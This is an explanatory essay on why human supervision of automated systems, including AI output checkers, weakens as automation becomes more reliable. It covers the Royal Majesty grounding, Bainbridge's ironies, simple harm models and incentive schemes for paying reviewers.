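# Why human supervision degrades as automation reliability rises

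## What supervising an automated system involves

In human supervision of automation, a machine does a task while a person watches, ready to step in when something goes wrong. Pilots supervise autopilots, control-room staff supervise power stations, drivers supervise cars that steer themselves, and a growing number of people check text and code written by AI systems. Most research on how well people do this comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. A recurring theme in that research is that people seem to get worse at catching a machine's failures as those failures become rarer.

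The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. An autopilot used GPS positions to keep the ship on a programmed track. The navigator had tested the equipment and found it in "perfect" order, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). At about 12:30 he compared the GPS position with that from Loran-C, an older radio navigation system, and the two agreed to within about a mile. Some twenty minutes later the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed alone. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change, as the NTSB explained in a letter on the accident, and it stopped correcting for wind and current.

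For the next day and a half the officers stood their watches and plotted the ship's position every hour from the GPS. On the second evening the chief officer picked up a radar target at about the time, bearing and distance at which he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He took it for the buoy, though glare off the sea kept him from seeing it. Lookouts later reported yellow and red lights; the second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing more. The master came to the bridge several times and checked progress against the plotted positions. The officers were checking throughout, but they were mostly comparing the automated system's data with other data from the same system. At about 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation,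 the company's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the cues.

A more reliable machine could make such a miss more likely without making the voyage more dangerous. Reliability is the share of occasions on which the automation does its task correctly. The miss rate is the share of its failures that the supervisor does not catch in time, and total harm is the total number of those uncaught failures. The mildest claim is that the miss rate rises with reliability. A stronger claim is that total harm rises too, at least over some range. The strongest is that total harm peaks somewhere in the middle, so that the most dangerous machine is reliable enough to make its supervisor complacent but not reliable enough to run alone.

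Supervisors can miss a larger share of failures without harm increasing. Suppose a machine fails ten times a year and its supervisor misses three of the failures. An improved version fails twice, and the supervisor misses one. The miss rate has risen from 30 to 50 percent, but the harm from missed failures has fallen by two thirds.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why supervision fails is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with process industries and takes some examples from the flight deck. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, places the paper in the context of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. After investigators found operator error there, managers, designers and regulators began calling for systems without operators. Bainbridge replied, in effect, that automated systems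 still have operators, whose job is now different and in some ways impossible.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates everything he can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support for doing them. These consist of monitoring whether the automatic system is working properly and, when it is not, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

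Operators need practised manual skills to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, and the output goes smoothly to the new level. A novice overshoots, and the output swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills, especially timing, fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a novice. If he takes over during a fault, his corrections may make the output swing, and he will then have trouble telling whether the swings come from the fault or from his corrections.

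Knowledge also fades without use. People easily retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge mentions a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need a feel for what the plant is doing at the moment, and this knowledge soon goes out of date. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. Someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time, and acts on whatever information is immediately visible.

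These problems are worse because operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. An operator in that situation should be more skilled and less busy than average, but one who has been supervising automation is out of practice and suddenly has a lot to do.

Citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge holds that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Her wording is absolute, whereas the laboratory finding was that performance declines. She concludes that an automatic alarm must do the monitoring. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and the operator will not watch the automatics effectively "if they have been operating acceptably for a long period". Requiring the operator to keep a log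 does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hourly positions on the *Royal Majesty*'s chart come close to being an example.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend can no longer be controlled, which is why Bainbridge wants automatic systems to "fail obviously". A GPS receiver that keeps supplying positions after it has lost its satellites makes its failure hard to notice.

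Her deepest objection is that even an attentive person cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because engineers install it to decide faster than a person and on more information. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the reason for automating was that human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear what basis the person has for judging them.

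Bainbridge also mentions a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She takes this as a sign of how much skill matters to the morale of people whose job has become very boring but very responsible. Whatever the operators' motive, running the process manually would also have kept them in practice.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" contains almost no original data. It describes several mechanisms that make supervision difficult, not all of which depend on reliability. A person cannot keep up with a faster computer, for example, however often the computer errs. The other mechanisms get worse as failures become rarer, because the operator sees fewer failures, the machine builds a longer record of working well, and the operator gets less practice at stepping in. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful systems may therefore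 need the greatest investment in operator training. These mechanisms give good reason to expect operators to miss a larger share of failures as reliability rises, but she did not address whether that increase outweighs the drop in the number of failures.

### The automation conundrum

Researchers now tend to quote the automation conundrum, a general statement that the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley named in *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017). As designers add automation to a system, and as that automation becomes more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to know and less able to take over. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) explains that more automation means automation that covers more functions, runs for longer, works at a higher level or carries out longer sequences of a task. Robustness is the range of conditions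 that the automation can handle.

The conundrum involves several variables. Manufacturers often increase all of them at once when they release a better system, so if drivers then pay less attention, that alone doesn't show whether reliability was the reason. Like Bainbridge's argument, the conundrum concerns what supervisors notice and can do. It is a generalization about the miss rate and does not predict that harm will rise.

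Failures can become rare quickly as automation improves. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) cites California test reports in which the cars of Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, covered 1,244 miles per disengagement in 2015 and 5,596 in 2017. A disengagement is an occasion when the automation stops driving and a person takes over. Someone driving a thousand miles a month would have gone from nearly one disengagement a month to about two a year. Human drivers averaged roughly 490,000 miles per crash. The comparison is loose because a disengagement is not a crash, but Endsley's point was that cars at this level of reliability still needed an alert person at the wheel.

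Writers on AI have adopted the argument largely unchanged. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, and claims that the more capable a system is, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. "Capable" is a looser word than "reliable", because an agent can become more capable by taking on harder work and still fail as often as before.

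### Inattention, deference and losing the thread

Situation awareness is the knowledge of current conditions that a person needs to do a task. A pilot, for example, must know the state of the aircraft, its surroundings and how the two affect each other (MITRE, 2021). Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving the relevant things, understanding them and predicting what they will do next. A supervisor who has lost situation awareness is "out of the loop". According to slides hosted by NASA, such a person may not notice that something is wrong, or may not understand what is wrong. Controlling a system by hand seems to help people notice failures. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one.

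People can protect themselves against an unreliable system by watching it more closely when it is likely to make mistakes. But that requires knowing when they don't understand the situation well, and Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it.

The vigilance decrement and complacency are often confused. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection of rare signals as time on watch passes, and it can affect someone who has nothing else to do. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, so that failures get missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one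 for attention. The word implies blame, which may not always be deserved. Checking a more reliable machine less often can be sensible, and it isn't obvious how much checking its failures warrant.

Automation bias is following an automated recommendation, or taking the absence of an alert as reassurance, instead of judging the evidence oneself. Unlike a complacent supervisor, who does not look at the evidence, a biased one may look at it and still defer to the automation. The *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer, for example, saw an echo on his radar but relied on the GPS position to decide what it was.

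Reliability is also different from the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to deciding and acting. A smoke alarm does very little but can be very reliable, while a car that steers, brakes and changes lanes does a great deal and may or may not be reliable.

### The levels of driving automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the engineering standard usually used to describe how driving is divided between person and car. It defines six levels. At Level 0 the person drives, with at most warnings and momentary help such as emergency braking. At Level 1 the car continuously controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, also called partial automation, it controls both, keeping its lane and its distance while the driver watches the road. A chart of the levels printed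 with SAE Update's *Driver distraction a major concern in semi-automated driving* (2022) includes the instruction "You must constantly supervise these support features". At Level 3 the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the person must take over when the car requests it. Level 4 is also limited to certain conditions but never requires the person to take over, and Level 5 extends this to all conditions.

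Level 2 matters most for the study of supervision because the car does nearly all the moment-to-moment work while the driver remains fully responsible for catching its mistakes. A level describes the role the design assigns to the driver, not what the driver actually does. In SAE International's example, someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, though a neglectful one. A level also does not measure reliability, so one Level 2 car may make mistakes far more often than another. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale and found a gap between its definitions and how those groups understand them.

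### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show that a peak in the middle follows from certain assumptions about how people divide their attention, but experiments have to test whether those assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments give the cleanest evidence on the miss rate because the experimenter sets the reliability, knows when every failure occurs and counts the misses. They are less realistic, however, because sessions are short, the stakes are low, and failures usually have to come much more often than on a real flight deck for there to be enough to count. Pooling many experiments makes the averages more stable but doesn't make the conditions more realistic.

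Aviation has trained professionals and real stakes, but its records include far fewer of the failures that pilots quietly dealt with than of those that led to trouble. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that their field treats the variability of human performance as a liability, even though most systems work only because people adjust to conditions that the designers did not foresee. If they are right, accident records leave out much of what supervisors catch, and a miss rate calculated from those records will be too high.

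Studies of drivers can follow ordinary people for weeks, but much of what they measure is where drivers' eyes and hands are, and a driver who glances at a phone has not necessarily missed a failure. Crash investigations can trace minute by minute how one failure got past one person, as the *Royal Majesty* inquiry did, but because they start from a miss, they cannot be used to estimate how often people miss failures. Crash statistics are the most direct measure of total harm, but they are hard to interpret because cars with Level 2 systems also have automatic emergency braking. That braking halves front-to-rear crashes, according to the article in SAE Update, so a good safety record may owe nothing to the automated steering.

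The most recent experiments study people who check AI output. These supervisors often have a finished piece of work and some time to judge it, so deference is probably a bigger danger than looking away. Deference is also harder to observe, since counting approvals would not reveal it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, points out that a user may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while attending only superficially to the details that need human judgment.

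## When higher reliability raises total harm and when it lowers it

The idea that partly capable machines cause the most trouble goes back at least to the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he argued that automation had reached an "intermediate level of intelligence". It could take over work that people used to do, but it could not handle every abnormal situation or keep people informed the way a human colleague naturally does.

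Norman's main examples came from aviation. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated until it could do no more, and by then the crew had no time to work out what was wrong. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight, the autopilot was quietly holding the wings level while fuel leaked from one side. The second officer mentioned an odd gauge reading that he could not explain. The captain then looked around the cockpit and saw that the control wheel had turned to the right, and the crew found the leak. Norman later took part in an informal rerun of this incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer again missed the position of the wheel, even though he had read the incident report.

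Norman also described a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The captain became incapacitated during the landing, and the first officer didn't realize it because this captain rarely answered him even when well. Norman concluded that the real cause was a lack of feedback. In the autopilot case, a first officer flying by hand would probably have mentioned that he was having to correct more and more, but the autopilot made its corrections without any such warning.

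He proposed making automation either less or more intelligent. He leaned towards more, because he thought the trouble with "overautomation" was that the machines were not powerful enough. In the meantime, he wanted designers to assume that errors would happen and to provide continual feedback. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to do this in general without irritating the crew.

Norman was not claiming here that accidents peak at intermediate reliability. He was writing about what automation could do and how well it communicated, which is closer to the degree of automation than to its reliability. He also reported that accident rates had been falling as automation spread. His later keynote talk, *The Human Side of Automation* (Norman, 2014), comes closer to the modern claim. In it he recalled having argued that automation was "most dangerous when it was mostly there", and he gave complacency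 as the reason. But he still expected partly automated cars to reduce the number of accidents, though he feared that the remaining ones would be bigger.

Gill Pratt, the head of the Toyota Research Institute, put the danger at much higher reliability. In a January 2017 interview with Ackerman, *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*, he said that "in some ways, the worst case" was a car that needed its driver once every 200,000 miles. Someone who replaces a car every 100,000 miles would meet one such failure for every two cars, and would be completely unprepared for it. That is a good reason to expect a high miss rate, but whether such a car would injure more people than one that needed help every week has to be calculated separately.

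### The condition for a peak

Let r be reliability, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let m(r) be the miss rate at that reliability. The machine fails on a fraction 1 − r of occasions, so total harm per occasion is

H(r) = (1 − r)·m(r).

Researchers in different fields have arrived at the same product. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) includes it in the total failure rate of a test car with a safety driver. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses it for people who correct an AI system's answers, in a study of how to pay them to keep checking.

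If the miss rate is constant, harm falls in a straight line as reliability rises. A supervisor who misses 10 percent of failures will let through errors in 4 percent of a machine's output if the machine is wrong 40 percent of the time, and in 1 percent if it is wrong 10 percent of the time. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) multiplies fixed human and AI miss rates in this way to argue that even an AI system with 60 to 70 percent accuracy can make a laboratory safer. It mentions complacency as a risk, but a calculation with fixed rates can't account for it. Koopman and Osyk, by contrast, expect supervision to become harder as the automation matures.

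When the miss rate does respond to reliability, differentiating H gives

H′(r) = (1 − r)·m′(r) − m(r),

so harm rises with reliability wherever

(1 − r)·m′(r) > m(r).

Higher reliability raises total harm only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the number of failures shrinks. If an upgrade halves the number of failures, the miss rate has to more than double before harm goes up.

If harm rises with reliability over some range, it must peak and then fall before reliability is perfect, because the miss rate cannot exceed 1. H(r) is therefore at most 1 − r, which reaches zero when the machine is perfect. That peak need not be the highest level of harm overall, because a machine that fails nearly all the time might do more, although few people would put such a machine into service.

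### Two invented supervisors

The following two supervisors are illustrations, and their miss rates do not come from any experiment.

Suppose an alert supervisor has a miss rate of m = r⁹. For example, she might stop watching after nine correct operations in a row and start again as soon as she learns of a failure. If failures are independent, the chance that the last nine operations all succeeded is r⁹. Suppose an inattentive supervisor has a miss rate of m = 0.5 + 0.5r, so he would miss half the failures even at r = 0, when every operation fails.

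| Reliability | Failures per 1,000 occasions | Alert supervisor's miss rate | Harm per 1,000 | Inattentive supervisor's miss rate | Harm per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.2% | 1 | 75% | 375 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 39% | 39 | 95% | 95 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 91% | 9 | 99.5% | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 99% | 1 | 99.95% | 1 |

With the alert supervisor, harm rises from about 1 to 39 per 1,000, peaking at a reliability of exactly 0.9, and then falls back to 1. With the inattentive supervisor, harm falls throughout, even though his miss rate also rises each time the machine improves.

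The alert supervisor does better than the other at every level of reliability. Total harm peaks in her case because she catches a bad machine's failures so well that her performance can fall a long way as reliability rises. Above 0.99 the two supervisors are almost equally useless, but this hardly matters because the machine rarely fails. Whether harm peaks therefore depends heavily on how well people supervise machines that fail often, which is easy to overlook when people worry only about reliable ones.

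The reliability at which harm peaks depends on how quickly the supervisor relaxes. If she stopped watching only after 99 correct operations in a row, harm would peak at a reliability of 0.99, at about 4 per 1,000 instead of 39. When a supervisor is slower to trust the machine, then, harm peaks at a higher reliability and the peak is much lower. "Intermediate reliability" therefore isn't a fixed number, and could be 90 percent for one task and 99.99 percent for another.

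### A limit on how much harm can rise

Suppose an upgrade cuts failures tenfold. If the supervisor then misses every remaining failure, which is the worst case, the number missed equals a tenth of the old number of failures. Total harm, counted as missed failures, can therefore rise only if the supervisor missed fewer than 10 percent of failures before the upgrade. The threshold is 1 percent for a hundredfold cut and 50 percent for a halving, so a large improvement in reliability is unlikely to increase total harm, and a small one is more able to.

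In the earlier example, a machine went from ten failures a year to two. Its supervisor had already been missing three a year, so the number of missed failures could not have risen, even if the supervisor missed both of the remaining ones.

The same test applies to Pratt's car, which would need its driver once every 200,000 miles. The Google test cars that Endsley cited covered about 5,600 miles per disengagement in 2017. If each disengagement counts as a failure, Pratt's car would fail about 36 times less often. It could do more harm per mile only if the drivers of the test cars had been missing fewer than about 3 percent of failures. Those drivers were trained and may well have been that good, so Pratt could be right about them. But drivers who were already missing one failure in ten would be safer in Pratt's car even if they missed every failure there.

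### What the formula leaves out

A company deciding whether to automate a task needs to know how well a person would do it without the machine. Suppose an unaided person makes 20 harmful errors per 1,000 occasions. In the example of the alert supervisor, automation with a reliability between roughly 76 and 97 percent would then do more harm than the unaided person, and automation outside that range would do less. The range would be narrower if the person made more errors. If the person made more than 39 per 1,000, automation would do less harm at every reliability, even where its harm peaks.

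Driving without automation causes very little harm per mile. RAND, an American research organization, put the figures for 2013 at 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Over the same distance, Pratt's car would need its driver to intervene 500 times. If each missed failure injured one person, the driver would have to catch about 85 percent of the failures to match ordinary driving. Many missed failures would hurt nobody, so the actual requirement is lower. Still, a car can be well past the level of reliability at which its total harm peaks and cause more harm than a person driving by hand.

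Comparison with an unaided worker also reveals a harm that the miss rate does not cover. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who combines her own evidence with an AI system's. If she weighs the two correctly, the pair is at least as accurate as either one alone. But if she trusts the AI fully and doesn't realize that she already has more than half of its evidence, she counts the shared part twice, and a more capable AI can make her less accurate. She may even do worse than she would alone, though she never stopped paying attention.

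People can also rely on automation too little. Kong and colleagues applied their model to 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with AI help. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than the people using it. A fair test of supervision should therefore include both the machine and the person working alone.

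Reliability can also increase how much people use a machine. A year's harm is H, the harm per occasion, multiplied by the number of occasions. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes this point about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions easier to produce. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. At that volume and with the same miss rate, the share of applications containing errors would have to fall by 63 percent to keep the number of undetected errors constant. But extra use also has benefits, and some of it replaces work that people would have done worse.

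*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses a formal model to show how extra use and lighter checking can go together. A worker with limited time sets up projects, lets an AI attempt them, and chooses how long to review each one, aiming for as many successful projects as possible. Suppose setting up a project takes one unit of time. Working alone, she does best by spending about 1.15 further units on each project, and 32 percent of them fail. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the model's equations imply that she should stop reviewing, so 50 percent fail. She has judged the AI's reliability perfectly, and her successes per unit of time rise from 0.32 to 0.50, but her failures rise from 0.15 to 0.50. A failed project in this model merely earns nothing, but the same choice could be terrible where a failure can injure someone.

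Supervisors may also misjudge reliability, especially when it changes. If the worker in this example believed that the AI succeeded half the time when it really succeeded about a fifth of the time, she would still stop reviewing, and her successes would fall to 0.21 per unit of time, fewer than she managed alone. Qi and Wang prove that improving the AI never reduces a worker's successful output if her beliefs are accurate, but can reduce it over part of the middle range if she overrates the AI enough.

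They argue that experience may not correct such beliefs because AI performance varies from task to task, new models arrive every few months, and people often learn whether the AI was right only if they follow its advice. The reason is simpler for Pratt's driver, who may own a car for its whole life without seeing it fail.

The formula H(r) applies only once the supervisor has adjusted to the machine's current reliability. If the alert supervisor is used to a reliability of 0.99 and the machine drops to 0.9 without her knowing, harm jumps to 91 per 1,000 and falls to 39 only as she adjusts. If the machine improves from 0.9 to 0.99, harm first drops to about 4 and then climbs to 9 as she relaxes. A study done just after an upgrade could therefore overstate the upgrade's lasting benefit.

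Failures also differ in severity, but H counts them all equally. If designers fix the easy failures first, the ones that remain may be harder to catch and worse when missed. Pratt made a similar point about driving, where most miles are very easy and a few are really hard. The bound above applies only to the number of missed failures. If supervisors were missing half of all failures, a tenfold cut in failures would reduce the number missed at least fivefold. But total harm could still rise if each remaining miss did more than five times as much damage, as in the big multi-car accidents that Norman feared.

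Norman suggests making automation less intelligent, and Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* lists a similar option for companies, which is to prefer less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. If the machine is already past the peak, making it less reliable increases harm. For the alert supervisor, lowering reliability from 0.99 to 0.9 would raise harm from 9 to 39 per 1,000 occasions. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 would reduce harm to 1, but she would have to catch 499 failures in every 1,000 occasions, and it might be simpler to do the job herself. Norman's proposal is more attractive if "less intelligent" means giving the machine a smaller job that it does well.

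### What a test would need to measure

An experiment would need at least three levels of reliability to find a peak, with more harm at the middle level than at either end. Two levels can show that harm rose or fell between them, but not that it rose and then fell. More levels would be better, since the peak could be almost anywhere. The experimenter should assign people to levels at random and keep the machine's job the same throughout, so that a change in the degree of automation isn't mistaken for a change in reliability.

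At each level of reliability, the experimenter must count both the failures the supervisor caught and the ones the supervisor missed. The failures should be equally hard to notice at every level. If they naturally become subtler as the machine improves, that is worth measuring separately. The experimenter also needs to record how much damage each missed failure would have done, and how often the supervisor overrode the machine when it was right.

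When failures are rare, measuring how often a supervisor misses them takes many occasions. Estimating a miss rate of around 50 percent to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 failures, which means 1,000 occasions at a reliability of 0.9 and 100,000 at 0.999. Adding extra failures to save time would make the machine less reliable, so the experiment would no longer measure supervision at the intended reliability. The experimenter could spread the occasions over many people, but each person would still need enough time with the machine to form a settled view of it.

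Researchers could test whether supervision is worth having at each level of reliability by comparing supervised performance with that of people alone and the machine alone on the same tasks. Outside the laboratory, they would also need to know how much more people used the machine as it improved, and what those people would have done without it.

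## Models of why a rational supervisor checks less

The miss rates of the alert and the inattentive supervisor were assumptions. Several researchers have instead worked out how much a supervisor would check if she weighed the effort of checking against its benefit. In most of their models, she checks less as the machine becomes more reliable because checking becomes less useful, and she would do so even if her mind never wandered.

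### How often to look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki applied this reasoning to complacency in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Someone watching several displays has to divide her looks among them, and she should look less often at a display that rarely shows anything wrong. If a failure comes and goes between two well-timed looks, she misses it without having made a mistake. Moray and Inagaki concluded that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, the experimenter also has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that she looked less often.

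Suppose each look costs a supervisor $1 in lost work, and an unnoticed failure costs $2 a minute. If she looks every T minutes, she finds a failure after T/2 minutes on average. With λ failures per minute, the average total cost per minute is 1/T + λT dollars, which is lowest when T = 1/√λ. She should therefore look every 10 minutes if the machine fails once every 100 minutes, but every 100 minutes if it fails once every 10,000. If an experiment counted a failure as missed after five minutes, her miss rate would rise from 50 to 95 percent with the more reliable machine. But over 10,000 minutes, failures would cost $100 instead of $1,000, and she would look a tenth as often.

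*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* found, by contrast, that the best sampling strategy in a flight simulation with one of several tasks automated did not depend on the automation's reliability. This can happen when failures must be caught by a deadline. Suppose a failure does no harm if a supervisor catches it within a minute, but a fixed amount of harm if she catches it later. Looking once a minute catches every failure in time, and looking every two minutes halves both the effort and the number caught in time. If looking is worth the effort, she should therefore look once a minute, and reliability affects only whether she should look at all. In earlier data, people with automation of constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently by this standard, but they improved over time, which one wouldn't expect if they were growing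 complacent.

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey agreed that complacency can only be judged against some standard of checking, but replied that some experiments had such a standard. In one by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, an automated aid diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system, and the experimenters knew which readings a person had to look up to verify each diagnosis. Participants often looked up fewer readings than they needed to. Moray and Inagaki could still object that this standard is full verification, which may not be worth the effort. But Parasuraman and Manzey also noted that people sometimes look directly at the evidence without taking it in, which a theory of how often to look can't explain.

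To tell the two accounts apart, an experiment has to record how often people check the machine as well as which failures they miss, either with an eye tracker or by making people open each reading. It has to score missed failures and neglected work in the same units, such as points that convert into pay, so that the experimenter can calculate the best rate of checking. It also has to measure how reliable people think the machine is. Someone who thinks a machine is 99 percent reliable when it is really 90 percent reliable will check too little, even if her rate is right for what she believes, and correcting her belief might be enough to fix that.

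### What checking costs an employer

When someone checks an AI system's work for pay, her employer has to make the checking worth her while. Yin and colleagues set up her choice as follows. The AI is wrong with probability p. She puts in effort e, at a cost to herself of c(e), and if the AI is wrong she finds and corrects the error with probability q(e). If the employer pays a bonus b for each correct final output, her expected payoff per item is

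b·[1 − p·(1 − q(e))] − c(e).

She adds effort until a little more would cost her as much as it earns:

b·p·q′(e) = c′(e).

Here q′(e) is the extra chance of catching an error from a little more effort, and c′(e) is the cost of that effort. To keep her effort the same, the employer must keep b·p the same, so the bonus b must grow as 1/p. When the AI's error rate p falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the bonus must rise tenfold.

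In the paper's simplest case, q(e) = e and c(e) = ½e², so catching twice as many errors costs the checker four times as much. For example, if the effort needed to catch every error cost the checker 40 cents per item, catching half of them would cost 10 cents.

| AI error rate | AI errors per 1,000 items | Bonus per correct item for her to catch half | Share she catches if the bonus stays at $40 | Errors that get through at $40, per 1,000 items |
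|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | $20 | 100% | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | $40 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.5% | 5 | $80 | 25% | 3.75 |
| 0.1% | 1 | $400 | 5% | 0.95 |

At a 1 percent error rate, the employer has to offer a $40 bonus to induce 10 cents' worth of effort, because that effort changes the result on only one item in 200. The employer also pays the bonus on nearly every item, since nearly all of them are correct anyway.

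With the bonus fixed at $40, total harm peaks at an intermediate reliability. Cutting the AI's error rate from 2 percent to 1 percent raises the number of errors that get through from 0 to 5 per 1,000 items, and further improvement brings it down again. If an error does exactly $40 of damage, damage and effort together still fall from 40 cents an item to 30 cents, because the checker saves more effort than the extra errors cost. If an error does far more damage than that to somebody else, her choice to check less could be a very bad one.

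The peak in total harm depends on the shape of the effort curve. Suppose instead that each extra minute of checking costs the same and catches the same fraction of the remaining errors. The checker then stops when the remaining chance of an error falls to a fixed level, which equals the cost of a minute's checking divided by the product of the bonus and the rate at which checking removes errors. As the AI improves, she reaches that level sooner, and total harm stays flat. Once the AI's own error rate is below that level, she doesn't check at all, and harm falls as the AI improves further. The miss rate rises in both versions, so we can't tell from people checking less whether total harm ever rises.

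In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called the employer's problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a company may rationally hold back the AI or run it without oversight, even where a person and an AI together would do the best work. Similarly, in an earlier model by Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), an organisation that wants effort from its staff invests less in making its AI reliable.

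Bastani and Cachon also favour AI with predictable weak spots. Suppose the AI still errs on 1 percent of items, but all the errors fall in a recognisable tenth of them. The error rate there is 10 percent, so by the formula a $4 bonus is enough to get half the errors caught, and the employer pays it on only a tenth of the items. The average cost per item drops from about $40 to about 40 cents. Cachon also advises, in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, making inspection faster or easier. That helps less in this example, since halving the cost of effort only halves the bonus.

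### Ways around the rising bonus

Yin and colleagues proved that as the AI's error rate approaches zero, the expected payment needed to sustain any given level of effort from a checker grows without limit. The result extends beyond simple bonuses to any payment that depends on whether outputs turn out to be correct, including payments based on random spot checks, overall accuracy or agreement with other checkers.

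For the more elaborate schemes, though, the proof shows only that pay must rise at least as fast as log(1/p), if the checker values each extra dollar equally. As the error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, that minimum rises by half, while a simple bonus rises tenfold. The true cost may rise faster, but the theorem alone doesn't show that every such scheme would be ruinously expensive at the error rates found in practice.

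The result also assumes that the employer can't fine the checker for errors that get through. At a 1 percent error rate, a $40 fine for each one would give her the same incentive as the $40 bonus, and she would expect to lose 20 cents an item. At 0.1 percent, the fine would have to be $400, but she would pay it a tenth as often, so her expected loss would be the same. A wage of 30 cents an item would cover both the fines and her effort, however reliable the AI became. Many checkers couldn't pay a $400 fine or wouldn't risk one. But people who supervise a machine that could injure them already face a large penalty, so the argument about bonuses does not directly apply to them.

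Yin and colleagues propose planting errors as a remedy. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a random fraction ρ of items and pays the checker a bonus b for each one she corrects. If she values money linearly, her effort satisfies ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e), so it does not depend on the AI's own error rate. In the earlier example, planting errors in 5 percent of items and paying $8 for each one corrected would get her to catch half of all errors. The bonuses would average 20 cents an item however reliable the AI is, and preparing the planted errors would cost extra.

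This works only if she can't recognise a planted error without doing the checking. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing mistakes it actually made, which should be harder to spot. They tested the scheme on survey and protein data, where it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 70 to 80 percent. But the checkers in those tests were simulated and responded to pay exactly as the model assumes, so the results don't show whether planted errors keep real people attentive.

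An employer could also pay for the checking itself. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds a reward proportional to verification effort and finds that workers in the model scrutinise AI output more, and that AI lowers quality for fewer of them. This incentive does not weaken as errors become rare. But the employer has to observe the effort, and workers may only appear to check, like Bainbridge's operators who wrote numbers in a log without noticing what they were.

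Pay can change how much real people rely on an AI, though the effect in one test was small. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. Suppose she values the effort of working it out at one penny, and a right answer is worth ten pence more to her than a wrong one. She should then accept the AI's answer even when it is up to ten percentage points less likely to be right than hers.

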